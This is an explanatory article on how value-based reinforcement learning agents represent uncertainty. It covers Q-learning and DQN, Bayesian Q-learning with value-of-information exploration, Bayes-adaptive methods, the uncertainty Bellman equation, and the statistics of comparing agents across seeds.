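# Belief and uncertainty in value-based reinforcement learning

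## What value-based agents learn and what a single number leaves out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. A value-based agent estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run and favors the actions with high estimates. Most such agents store each estimate as a single number, called a point estimate, with no record of how much evidence supports it. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have also built agents that represent their own uncertainty, for instance by replacing the number with a probability distribution or by using several networks whose estimates can differ.

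The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, such as a position in a maze, and picks an action $a$. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth about 3.5 now.

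The Q-value of an action in a state, as Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, define it, is the expected discounted reward for taking that action and following a given policy from then on. The Q-values of the best possible policy, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

The value of an action, $Q^*$, is the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally without planning by taking the action with the largest value in each state.

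### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

The agent does not know the probabilities behind the expectation, so it cannot solve the equation directly. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses one observed step at a time instead. The agent starts with an arbitrary table of values and after each step changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

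Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each update, called a backup, moves the old value part of the way towards the target in brackets. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then 10, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the entry to 5.5. Because the target is itself partly an estimate, errors in the entries for later states spread to those for earlier states. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates also makes the target too high on average, which is called overestimation bias.

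Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and a separate table entry for every state and action, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. The theorem describes only the limit, and after forty visits to a state, nothing in the table shows how far an entry is from its final value.

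A table of Q-values is impractical when the state is a screen image, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaces it with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes in the last four frames of an Atari game and outputs one Q-value for each of the 4 to 18 possible actions. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's value and the Q-learning target. The agent stores its recent experience, up to a million frames, in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of 32 steps. Random sampling avoids training on runs of consecutive frames, which are very similar. It also dampens a feedback loop in which an agent that currently prefers moving left sees mostly the left of the screen and learns only from that. To explore, the agent uses an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, acting at random with probability $\epsilon$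 and otherwise taking the action with the highest value. The 2015 version of the algorithm added a target network, a second copy of the network that computes the values used in the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes how the main network's weights are copied to the target network only once every fixed number of steps, so the target network stays unchanged in between. The 2013 agent already beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

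### Two coins with the same estimate

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, use coin tossing to show that a point estimate doesn't record how confident an agent is. Their agent keeps one estimated probability of heads for each coin, but how far a new toss should move that estimate depends on how confident the agent already is in it.

Two coins each pay 1 for heads and nothing for tails. One has landed heads once in two tosses, and the other 1,000 times in 2,000. The estimated value of each is 0.5, although the second estimate is based on a thousand times as much data. A Beta distribution would be a fuller record. It is a curve over all possible probabilities of heads, and its shape is determined by two counts. *Active Model Selection* (2012) starts both counts at 1, which makes every probability equally likely, then adds one to the first count for each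 head and one to the second for each tail. The mean is the first count divided by the sum of the two. The starting curve is called the prior, and the curve after the tosses is the posterior, the belief that results from updating the prior on the data by Bayes' rule.

| | First coin | Second coin |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses so far | 2 | 2,000 |
| Estimated probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the belief | 0.22 | 0.011 |
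| Estimate after one more head | 0.6 | 0.50025 |
| Chance that the true probability is above 0.55 | 43% | below 1 in 100,000 |

An agent with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 would move both estimates to 0.55 after one more head. That step is half the right size for the first coin and about two hundred times too large for the second. Exploration goes wrong as well. If a third coin is known to land heads 55% of the time, the agent should still toss the first coin some more, since it may well be better, but not the second. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent with point estimates cannot tell the two apart, so it picks them equally often when it explores at random.

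For coins, the updates can be repaired with a learning rate that shrinks with the number of visits, which the convergence theorem allows, because such a schedule amounts to keeping a count next to the estimate. Counts can also guide exploration. But Lu and colleagues point out that separate counts do not capture how evidence about one state and action bears on others. And in problems with many steps, an agent may have taken an action a thousand times and still know little about its Q-value, if the action leads to states where the agent has hardly any experience.

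### Ignorance and randomness

The standard deviation in the table measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and can be reduced by collecting more. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment or the policy, which more data does not reduce. Lu and colleagues illustrate both with arcade games. An agent that meets an unfamiliar game has epistemic uncertainty about how the game responds to its actions. In Tetris, the shape of the next piece is aleatoric because it is random even for a player who knows the game perfectly. After 2,000 tosses, the second coin has little epistemic uncertainty left, but its next toss is as unpredictable as before. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks slowly. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the error of the best estimators for coin tosses and many other problems falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ observations, so halving the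 error takes four times the data.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that learning algorithms usually do not separate uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to randomness, and that the source might not matter to an agent forced to make a prediction. That seems right for a single bet on the next toss, where both coins in the table offer the same odds. But a reinforcement learning agent's actions determine which data it gets, so it can act to reduce its ignorance, whereas trying to reduce randomness this way is wasted effort.

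### What a belief can be about

A subjective belief is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to something it does not know. In value-based reinforcement learning, the unknown can be a value, an environment or an action.

A belief about values is a distribution over the possible values of $Q(s,a)$. One common approximation is an ensemble. In the simplified version that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent trains several Q-networks separately on the same data with random perturbations, and uses how much their estimates differ as a measure of the belief's width. Each network adds computation, so ensembles typically have no more than ten, which makes their estimate of the uncertainty coarse.

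A belief about environments is a distribution over the rules that generate states and rewards. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two coins, where the unknown environment is the pair of probabilities $(p_1, p_2)$ and a prior over each coin's bias is also a prior over environments. Such a belief contains more information than a belief about values, since it also covers observations that are irrelevant to reward, and it can become too large to be practical. An agent that knows it will play one of $K$ arcade games needs at most $\log_2 K$ bits to identify which one. For a robot that may have to work in any physical setting, Lu and colleagues consider the number of bits intractable.

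A belief about actions gives the probability that each action is the best one, and some methods use probabilities over actions in place of the maximum in the backup. This is the most compact of the three beliefs, but it leaves out how much evidence the agent has, which the agent needs for learning. By symmetry, the belief about which of the two coins is better is fifty-fifty, and it would also be fifty-fifty after 2,000 tosses of each coin with equal results. One more head from the first coin should shift the belief a good deal in the first case and very little in the second, but the agent can't tell which case it is in from the two probabilities alone. An agent can work out a belief about values from a belief about environments, and a belief about actions from a belief about values, but it can't do either in reverse.

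### One belief, opposite uses

Suppose an agent's belief about the Q-value of action A has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and its belief about action B has mean 8 and standard deviation 0.5. If the agent compares only the means, it picks A. An optimistic agent that adds one standard deviation to each mean also picks A, by 14 to 8.5. A pessimistic agent that subtracts one standard deviation from each mean picks B, by 7.5 to 6.

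The optimistic and pessimistic agents hold the same belief. Which one acts sensibly depends on whether new rewards can correct a mistake. An agent that is still interacting with its environment can reasonably try A, because the rewards will lower its estimate if A turns out badly, and if A turns out well the agent has found something better than B. In offline learning, B is the safer choice, because the agent has only a fixed dataset and no new reward will correct an estimate of 10 that rests on a few lucky records.

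The pessimistic agent switches to B only if it subtracts more than about 0.57 standard deviations. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one value for each action from its belief and takes the action with the higher draw, instead of making a fixed adjustment. If the two beliefs are independent bell curves, it picks B about 31% of the time.

All of this assumes that the 4 measures ignorance about A's average. In *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) separate the belief about the mean return, which on average narrows as data comes in, from the return distribution, the spread of the total rewards, which data does not narrow. If A were a slot machine known to pay 10 on average with a standard deviation of 4, there would be nothing left to learn about its Q-value, and an uncertainty bonus based on the 4 would be a mistake that more data never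 corrected. Schmitt and colleagues note that an agent that explored based on the return's spread would keep choosing the action with the noisiest return. Subtracting that spread would express a dislike of risk rather than caution about limited data, and the penalty would remain after any number of observations.

### Reading the experimental evidence

Researchers who compare agents also face an estimation problem, because the same algorithm can do well on one run and badly on the next. Training starts from random network weights, exploration is partly random, and the environment often is too. Researchers therefore usually train each agent several times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generators) and report the average return over the runs and a measure of spread.

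Two measures of spread are common: the standard deviation between seeds, which describes how much individual runs vary, and the 95% confidence interval, which describes how uncertain their average is. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) computes the interval as $\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\mu$ is the mean over $n$ runs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval extends about 17.5 points either side of the mean for five runs and 3.9 points for a hundred. The five-run interval is too narrow because the factor 1.96 relies on a normal approximation. The usual small-sample correction replaces 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the interval to about 25 points either side.

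Scores in different games are on different scales, so researchers normalise them. For Atari the formula is usually (agent − random) / (human − random), which gives 0 for random play and 1 for an average human. They then take the mean or median over all games, but neither summarises the scores very well. A few games can dominate the mean. For example, two well-known agents have normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. The median would not change if an agent scored zero on nearly half the games.

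Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed how unreliable such summaries are with few seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, they ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. When the team drew small sets of runs at random from each algorithm's 100, the median score varied enough to put the ranking of some algorithms in doubt. Estimating the median reliably took roughly 50 to 100 runs. Few groups have the computing power for that many, since five runs on each of the fifty-odd games in the full Atari benchmark already take more than 1,000 days of training on a graphics processor.

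The choice of which score to report mattered just as much. Some papers reported the best score during training and others the score at the end, and on Atari 100k these two conventions differed by more than the algorithms actually did. Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals that pool runs across games, and the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of all runs and averages the rest. Detecting the same improvement takes far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

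They also revisited older comparisons, including one between the deep Q-network and C51, an agent that learns return distributions and was reputed to be substantially better. When the deep Q-network used the more modern Adam optimiser, the intervals for the two agents overlapped considerably. Part of C51's apparent advantage may have come from the optimiser rather than the distributions.

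## Bayesian Q-learning: a probability distribution for every Q-value

A table of Q-values can also store how reliable each value is, using a few more numbers per entry. In *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), Dearden, Friedman and Russell developed a method in which the agent keeps a probability distribution for every Q-value and updates it by Bayes' rule. Later researchers have corrected one of the paper's formulas and disputed what such distributions mean.

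The return from an action is random, and the Q-value is its mean. Dearden and colleagues assume that the return follows a normal distribution with a mean and variance unknown to the agent. They appeal to the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many random terms is roughly normal. The argument works best when the discount factor is close to 1 and rewards are frequent. It works less well when the only reward comes at the end, as in a maze with a single prize at the exit.

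### Four numbers per entry

The agent needs a joint belief about the mean $\mu$ and the precision $\tau$, which is one divided by the variance. Dearden and colleagues use the normal-gamma distribution, which keeps its form when the agent updates it on normally distributed data. The agent therefore only stores four numbers, $(m, \lambda, \alpha, \beta)$, for each state and action:

$$p(\mu,\tau) \propto \tau^{1/2}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lambda\tau(\mu-m)^2}\; \tau^{\alpha-1} e^{-\beta\tau}$$

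Here $m$ is the estimated Q-value and $\lambda$ is the number of observed returns that the estimate is worth. The other two describe the belief about the precision (this $\alpha$ is not the learning rate). If the agent could watch $n$ complete returns with mean $\bar{x}$, and their squared distances from that mean added up to $S$, the new numbers would be:

$$\lambda' = \lambda + n, \quad m' = \frac{\lambda m + n\bar{x}}{\lambda'}, \quad \alpha' = \alpha + \frac{n}{2}, \quad \beta' = \beta + \frac{S}{2} + \frac{n\lambda(\bar{x}-m)^2}{2\lambda'}$$

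Take a prior of (0, 1, 2, 1) and four returns with mean 1 and variance 0.5, so that $S$ is 2.

| | Before | After four returns |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $\lambda$ | 1 | 5 |
| $\alpha$ | 2 | 4 |
| $\beta$ | 1 | 2.4 |
| Estimated variance of the return, $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Variance of the belief about the mean, $\beta/(\lambda(\alpha-1))$ | 1 | 0.16 |

The last two rows separate randomness from ignorance. Only the variance in the last row keeps shrinking with more data, because $\lambda$ keeps growing.

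### Two ways of choosing an action

An agent that always took the action with the highest $m$ would ignore everything else it had stored. Dearden and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first, Q-value sampling, is Thompson sampling from the beliefs about the means. The agent picks each action with the probability that the action is best, but doesn't consider how much better the action might be.

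The other method adds a bonus to each action's estimated Q-value, $m$, and takes the action with the highest sum. The bonus is the value of perfect information (VPI), the improvement the agent would expect from learning the action's true Q-value, $\mu$. Learning $\mu$ only helps if it changes the agent's choice. For the action with the best estimate, $m_1$, this happens when $\mu$ is below the second-best estimate. For any other action, it happens when $\mu$ is above $m_1$, and the gain is then $\mu - m_1$. VPI is the gain averaged over the agent's belief about $\mu$.

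Suppose one action is known to be worth 10 and the belief about another is a bell curve with mean 8. If the standard deviation is 4, VPI is 0.79 and the mean plus VPI is 8.79. That is below 10, so the agent doesn't try the uncertain action. A standard deviation of 8 raises VPI to 2.29 and the total to 10.29, so the agent tries it. Under Q-value sampling, the same change would only raise the chance of picking the uncertain action from 31% to 40%. As Dearden and colleagues acknowledge, VPI somewhat overestimates the benefit of trying an action, because one try gives the agent one more observation and not the true value.

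The 1998 paper also gave a formula for VPI that avoids numerical integration, but it was wrong. Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, in *Decentralized Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Online Agent Collaboration* (2012), traced the error to a term that depends on the size of $m$ when it should depend on the gap between $m$ and the rival estimate. Their corrected formula for an action that does not currently look best is:

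$$\text{VPI} = (m-m_1)\Pr(\mu>m_1) + \frac{\Gamma(\alpha-\frac{1}{2})\sqrt{\beta}}{\Gamma(\alpha)\sqrt{2\pi\lambda}}\left(1+\frac{\lambda(m_1-m)^2}{2\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{2}-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For the belief (0.8, 5, 4, 2.4) and a best estimate of 1, the corrected VPI is 0.075 and the original formula gives 0.059. Adding 10 to every value should change nothing, since all the gaps stay the same. The corrected VPI indeed stays at 0.075, but the original drops to −0.058, which is impossible for an average of gains that are never negative.

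### Learning from one reward at a time

The update above needs samples of the full return, but the agent observes only a single reward $r$ and the next state. It also has a belief about the return from the action that looks best in that state, and Dearden and colleagues propose two ways of using this belief.

Moment updating treats the step as if the agent had seen a huge number of returns that together count as one observation. Each return is $r$ plus a discounted draw from the belief about the successor. Only the mean and the mean square of these imaginary returns matter, and both have simple formulas. However, the belief about the action's mean return narrows too fast. For example, suppose the action and its successor both start at the prior (0, 1, 2, 1), with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. After 100 such updates, with no change in the belief about the successor, the variance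 of the belief about the action's mean return would be down to 0.016. But the successor's Q-value still has a variance of 1, which alone should keep the variance for the action at about 0.81. Moment updating adds this uncertainty to the estimated variance of the return, as if it were randomness in the returns themselves. Later methods explicitly pass the variance of the successor's Q-value back to the action.

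In mixture updating, the agent works out what its new belief would be for every possible value of the remaining return, and averages these beliefs according to how likely each value is. The average is no longer a normal-gamma distribution, so the agent replaces it with the closest normal-gamma distribution, which requires numerical integration at every step.

Dearden and colleagues proved that, with moment updating, the means converge to the true Q-values and the variances converge to zero if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Q-value sampling satisfies this condition, but VPI may not, because it can stop trying an action. They conjectured, but did not prove, that mixture updating converges too.

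### The 1998 experiments

The team compared the four combinations with older exploration methods on three small problems, with ten runs each. In the chain, the agent can collect small rewards near the start or walk to the far end for a larger one, and its actions go wrong 20% of the time. In the loop problem, it can follow one circuit for a reward of 1 per lap or another for a reward of 2. The maze has 264 states, and the agent should collect three flags before it reaches the goal. The table gives the average total reward in the second phase of training and, for the maze, in the first phase as well. A phase is 1,000 steps in the chain and loop problems and 20,000 in the maze.

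| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze, first phase | Maze, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action, sometimes random | 1,611 | 198 | 105 | 161 |
| Boltzmann (higher values more likely) | 1,623 | 200 | 195 | 1,024 |
| Interval estimation (top of a confidence interval) | 1,543 | 200 | 246 | 506 |
| IEQL+ (also backs up an exploration bonus) | 2,557 | 293 | 269 | 253 |
| Q-value sampling, moment updating | 1,894 | 263 | 133 | 176 |
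| Q-value sampling, mixture updating | 1,307 | 237 | 128 | 122 |
| VPI, moment updating | 2,234 | 340 | 403 | 660 |
| VPI, mixture updating | 2,417 | 340 | 818 | 1,100 |

VPI with mixture updating clearly learned the maze fastest. By the second phase, Boltzmann exploration, which uses only point estimates, had nearly caught up, and the remaining gap is within the noise for ten runs. In the chain, IEQL+ scored slightly higher than VPI, but that difference is also within the noise. In the loop, three runs apparently never left the worse circuit, because seven runs at 400 and three at 200 would give exactly the mean of 340 and the reported standard deviation of 91.7.

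Q-value sampling did badly in the maze, which suggests that a distribution over Q-values is not much use without a good way to choose actions from it. The team tuned every method separately for each problem and warned that all the scores were probably somewhat optimistic. The VPI scores may also have been calculated with the faulty formula.

### Are the beliefs independent?

Bayesian Q-learning stores a separate belief about the Q-value of each state and action, and assumes that these Q-values are independent. Dearden and colleagues considered this assumption harmless for the prior but admitted that it probably fails once data come in, because the Bellman equation links the Q-values.

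*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) gives a small example. From a single state, the first action gives a reward of −1 and leads back to the same state, and the second ends the episode. There is no discounting, and the agent has tried only the first action. The Bellman equation then requires the two actions' values to satisfy $Q_1 = -1 + \max(Q_1, Q_2)$, which holds only if $Q_2 = Q_1 + 1$. So the agent has little idea how large either value is, but it can be certain that the second action is better.

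If both values start with independent normal distributions of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, each has a standard deviation of about 7 in the exact posterior. An agent that stored these two beliefs separately would calculate a 54% chance that the second action is better, when the correct figure is 100%.

Separate beliefs can still support good exploration if they are wide enough. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) keeps an independent bell curve for each Q-value, with variance inversely proportional to the number of visits. The paper shows that a Q-learning update with a learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th visit is exactly Bayes' rule for such a belief if the targets are unbiased. Because the targets contain earlier, biased estimates, the agent instead uses a learning rate of $(H+1)/(H+n)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With $H = 10$,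 the hundredth target gets a weight of 10% instead of 1%, so early errors fade sooner.

Agrawal and colleagues proved that the reward this agent loses while learning grows at most as $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps. No algorithm can do better than $H\sqrt{SAT}$. But the proof only works with very wide beliefs. For $H = 10$, the estimates start at 10, and after 100 visits the standard deviation is still about 25. A distribution this wide is hard to interpret as a description of what the agent knows about the Q-value.

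### A belief over whole environments

An agent's belief over environments automatically captures how Q-values depend on one another, because each possible environment has its own consistent set of Q-values. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) takes this approach. It computes the optimal values for each set of environment parameters, which turns a posterior over parameters into a posterior over optimal policies.

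That still leaves out the fact that the agent will learn more as it acts. The Bayes-adaptive decision process includes it by replacing the state with the whole history $h$ of states, actions and rewards. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, write its Bellman equation as:

$$Q^*(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(h',a')\,\right]$$

The expectation averages over environments according to the posterior given $h$. Since the longer history $h'$ contains the new observation, the value of an action includes the reward the agent can later gain by using what it learns, so the agent needs no separate rule for exploration. A policy that solves the equation is called Bayes-optimal, and no other policy collects more reward on average under the same prior.

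For example, an agent has two tosses and chooses between two coins for each. It knows that one coin lands heads 55% of the time. It has never tossed the other and considers every probability of heads equally likely. Each head earns a reward of 1, with no discounting. Tossing the known coin twice earns 1.1 on average. Tossing the new coin first earns 0.5 on average from that toss. If it lands heads, the estimate for the new coin rises to 2/3 and the agent tosses it again. If it lands tails, the agent switches to the known coin. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108, so the new coin is the better first choice even though its initial estimate is lower.

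The agent cannot solve larger problems exactly, for three reasons. It can compute the posterior over environments exactly only for simple families of models. Averaging over environments requires integrating over as many dimensions as the model has parameters. The agent also has to plan for every possible history, and even with only two actions and two outcomes per step, there are more than a trillion histories of 20 steps.

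Approximations also take a lot of computation. Teacy and colleagues simulated six drones that had to cooperate to observe vehicles on a road. Their model-based agents kept counts of how often each action led to each state, drew several environments from the resulting belief and solved each one. These agents took 11 seconds on average to choose an action, compared with 0.2 seconds for a version of Bayesian Q-learning with the corrected formula and 0.04 seconds for ordinary Q-learning. Both Bayesian methods needed far fewer steps to learn than ordinary Q-learning, but Bayesian Q-learning was more sensitive to the choice of prior than the model-based method.

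### What the posterior describes

Because the exact method takes so much computation, most researchers have kept to beliefs about values, with a neural network in place of the table. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) argues that such an agent's posterior is over the result of the Bellman operator rather than over Q-values. The Bellman operator applies one exact backup to the current network. Bayes' rule would give a belief about the Q-value if each target were the true value plus noise. But the target is a reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state, so on average it equals the result of that backup.

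Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state is worth 2, but the network estimates its value as 10. The targets are then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with enough data the posterior concentrates at 10, although the true Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The agent has correctly learned the average of its targets, which were computed from a wrong estimate of the next state's value.

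In their framework, the agent therefore adjusts the Q-network until its output matches the average of the posterior over backups. They proved that with unlimited data this posterior concentrates on the true Bellman operator, or on the closest one that the model can represent. Changing the Q-network also changes the targets and hence the posterior, and the adjustment has to account for this. Earlier methods ignored this dependence, so their updates need not minimise any fixed objective and may fail to converge.

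A correct posterior alone does not make an agent explore well. In the 2024 paper, Fellows and colleagues argue that earlier value-based methods solve one of two simplified problems, and both simplifications fail on the two coins. A myopic agent plans as if its present belief would never change. It expects a reward of 0.5 from the new coin on the second toss as well, so it never tries that coin. Other agents average the optimal Q-values of all possible environments, which amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, whatever that action is. Such an agent also starts with the known coin, because it expects to know everything about the new one by the second toss anyway.

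The loss in the coin example is tiny, but Fellows and colleagues proved that it can be arbitrarily large. Their counterexample is the tiger problem, in which an agent can listen before it must open one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Listening would be pointless if the agent knew which environment it was in, so an agent that uses Thompson sampling over environments never listens.

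They also proved that a belief about backups can be enough for Bayes-optimal behavior if the Q-values depend on the history. This matters in practice because a backup produces one number, whereas a next state may have many dimensions. With a standard method, estimating a bell curve to a given accuracy takes 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten.

The Bayesian exploration network implements this with three networks. A recurrent network, which can process sequences, turns the history and an action into a Q-value. A second network models the randomness of the target given that value, and a third approximates the posterior over the second network's parameters. The agent takes only a few training steps after each observation, so it is approximately Bayes-optimal rather than exactly so.

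The team tested the new agent on a search-and-rescue task on a 7 × 7 grid with four victims, eight hazards and an option to listen. An ensemble method called BootDQN+Prior never learned to listen. In another test, after training in similar environments, the new agent rescued every victim in its first episode in an unfamiliar one. A version whose Q-values did not depend on the history kept running into hazards. The results support the theory, but the team designed the task around the weakness it had identified.

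### Treating the reward as the data

Guo and colleagues object to bootstrapped targets for a further reason. When the targets come from the latest estimates, the probability model changes with every update, so the width of the posterior has no fixed meaning. They use the observed reward as the data and leave the Q-values on both sides of the backup unknown. Without discounting, the Bellman equation becomes:

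$$r = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] + \text{noise}$$

Each observed step makes tables of Q-values that violate this equation less probable. The agent's belief is the prior after these updates, and it keeps relations between Q-values such as $Q_2 = Q_1 + 1$.

When rewards are not random, only tables that satisfy the equations exactly remain possible. These form a thin surface that is hard to sample from, so the team adds artificial noise, called the tolerance, and gradually lowers it. Too much tolerance can lead to wrong choices even when the agent has tried everything. For example, if one route gives 1 more reward at the first step but 0.5 less in total, the posterior favors this worse route once the squared tolerance exceeds half the prior variance. In a follow-up paper, *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem*, Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) show that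 the relaxed posterior, unlike the exact one, can also put much of its weight on policies that never reach the goal.

Guo and colleagues tested their agent on Deep Sea, a grid in which a diver sinks one row per step. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only treasure lies in the bottom right corner. They compared the agent with posterior sampling over environments, a strong earlier method. Over five runs per grid size, the number of episodes needed grew as the depth to the power 3.4 for the new agent and 6.8 for the older one, so doubling the depth multiplied the learning time by about 11 and 111 respectively. However, the new agent had the advantage of learning an action's transition probabilities exactly on the first try.

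To achieve this accuracy, the agent represents its belief with up to 100 complete tables of Q-values and checks them against all past data at each update, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of steps. The largest grid was 40 rows deep, with 820 cells. For large or continuous state spaces, the average over next states in the equation is also hard to compute, and Guo and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

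## How uncertainty about later steps reaches earlier values

Suppose an agent has walked down a corridor a thousand times but never opened the door at the end. It knows the reward for each step and where the step leads, so its local uncertainty, which concerns only the immediate reward and next state, is zero along the corridor. Its value uncertainty is not zero, because the value of the first step includes any reward behind the door. Walking the corridor again would not reduce that uncertainty, which is why moment updating in Bayesian Q-learning becomes overconfident.

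An agent that looked only at local uncertainty would have no reason to enter the corridor. Researchers have therefore developed backups that carry uncertainty from later steps to earlier ones, much as Q-learning carries reward.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived such a backup for the variance of the agent's belief about a Q-value. They start from a belief over environments. Each environment drawn from it has mean rewards $\hat\mu$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$, and under a fixed policy $\pi$ its Q-values satisfy:

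$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat\mu(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

The value uncertainty is the variance of $\hat Q(s,a)$ across these environments. If the agent never returns to a state within an episode, its error about the present reward is independent of its errors about later steps, so their variances add. The sum on the right is an average over next states and actions, and the variance of an average is at most the average of the variances. Each term in it can be wrong for two reasons: the agent may misjudge the chance of reaching the next state, or the next state's Q-value. Errors about the reward and the transition go into a local term, $\nu$, and errors about the next Q-value pass back through the equation:

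$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[u(s',a')\right]$$

The solution $u$ is never smaller than the true variance. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81. (The proof itself has no discounting, and the team added the squared discount in its algorithm.) The local term is:

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\,\hat\mu(s,a) + Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat P(s'|s,a)}{\mathbb{E}\,\hat P(s'|s,a)}$$

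where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest size a Q-value can have. With standard priors, the local term is at most a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action.

Suppose an agent in a three-step chain with no branches is certain about the first two steps, but its belief about the last reward has a variance of 4. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
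| Local variance | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Variance passed back from the next step | 0.81 × 3.24 = 2.62 | 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 | 0 |
| Value variance | 2.62 | 3.24 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2 |

If the chain has an estimated value of 9 and another action is certain to be worth 10, an agent that adds one standard deviation to its estimates will try the chain, because its total of 10.62 exceeds 10. If the agent instead added a bonus based on the local uncertainty at the first step, it would never try the chain.

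The theorem requires a fixed policy, bounded mean rewards and episodes in which no state occurs twice. The last condition matters most. Suppose an action gives an unknown average reward and always leads back to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is ten times the average reward, so a variance of 1 for the average reward means a variance of 100 for the value. The equation instead gives a variance of about 5.3, the solution of $u = 1 + 0.81u$, because it treats the errors on successive visits as independent when they are the same error. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that a task with a fixed number of steps can always meet the condition if the agent treats the same state at different times as different states, though the agent then has to learn about each copy separately.

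### Adding variances instead of standard deviations

Many earlier exploration methods add a bonus to the reward at every step, proportional to the standard deviation of the local estimate. Summing these bonuses along a path exaggerates the uncertainty when the errors are independent. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare a single reward with a chain of ten smaller rewards whose variances add up to the same total. After trying both options equally often, the agent is equally uncertain about them. But the summed bonus for the chain is $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2) times too large, so the agent must take the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses match. In 500 simulated runs where the single reward was better, the agent with summed bonuses took much longer to discover this than one using the uncertainty Bellman equation.

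The team also added the equation to the deep Q-network. The last hidden layer turns a state into a list of features, $\phi(s)$, and the agent keeps a matrix $\Sigma_a$ that summarises the features of all states in which it has taken action $a$. The quantity $\phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\phi(s)$ is small for familiar combinations of features and replaces the inverse visit count as the local variance. A second output of the network learns $u$ from the target $\phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\phi(s) + \gamma^2u(s',a')$. The agent then acts by Thompson sampling, with the standard deviation scaled by a tuned constant.

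| Agent on 57 Atari games | Median score (human = 100) | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 79 | 21 |
| With a bonus from local standard deviations | 77 | 24 |
| With variances passed back one step at a time | 95 | 26 |
| With variances passed back over 150 steps | 126 | 35 |

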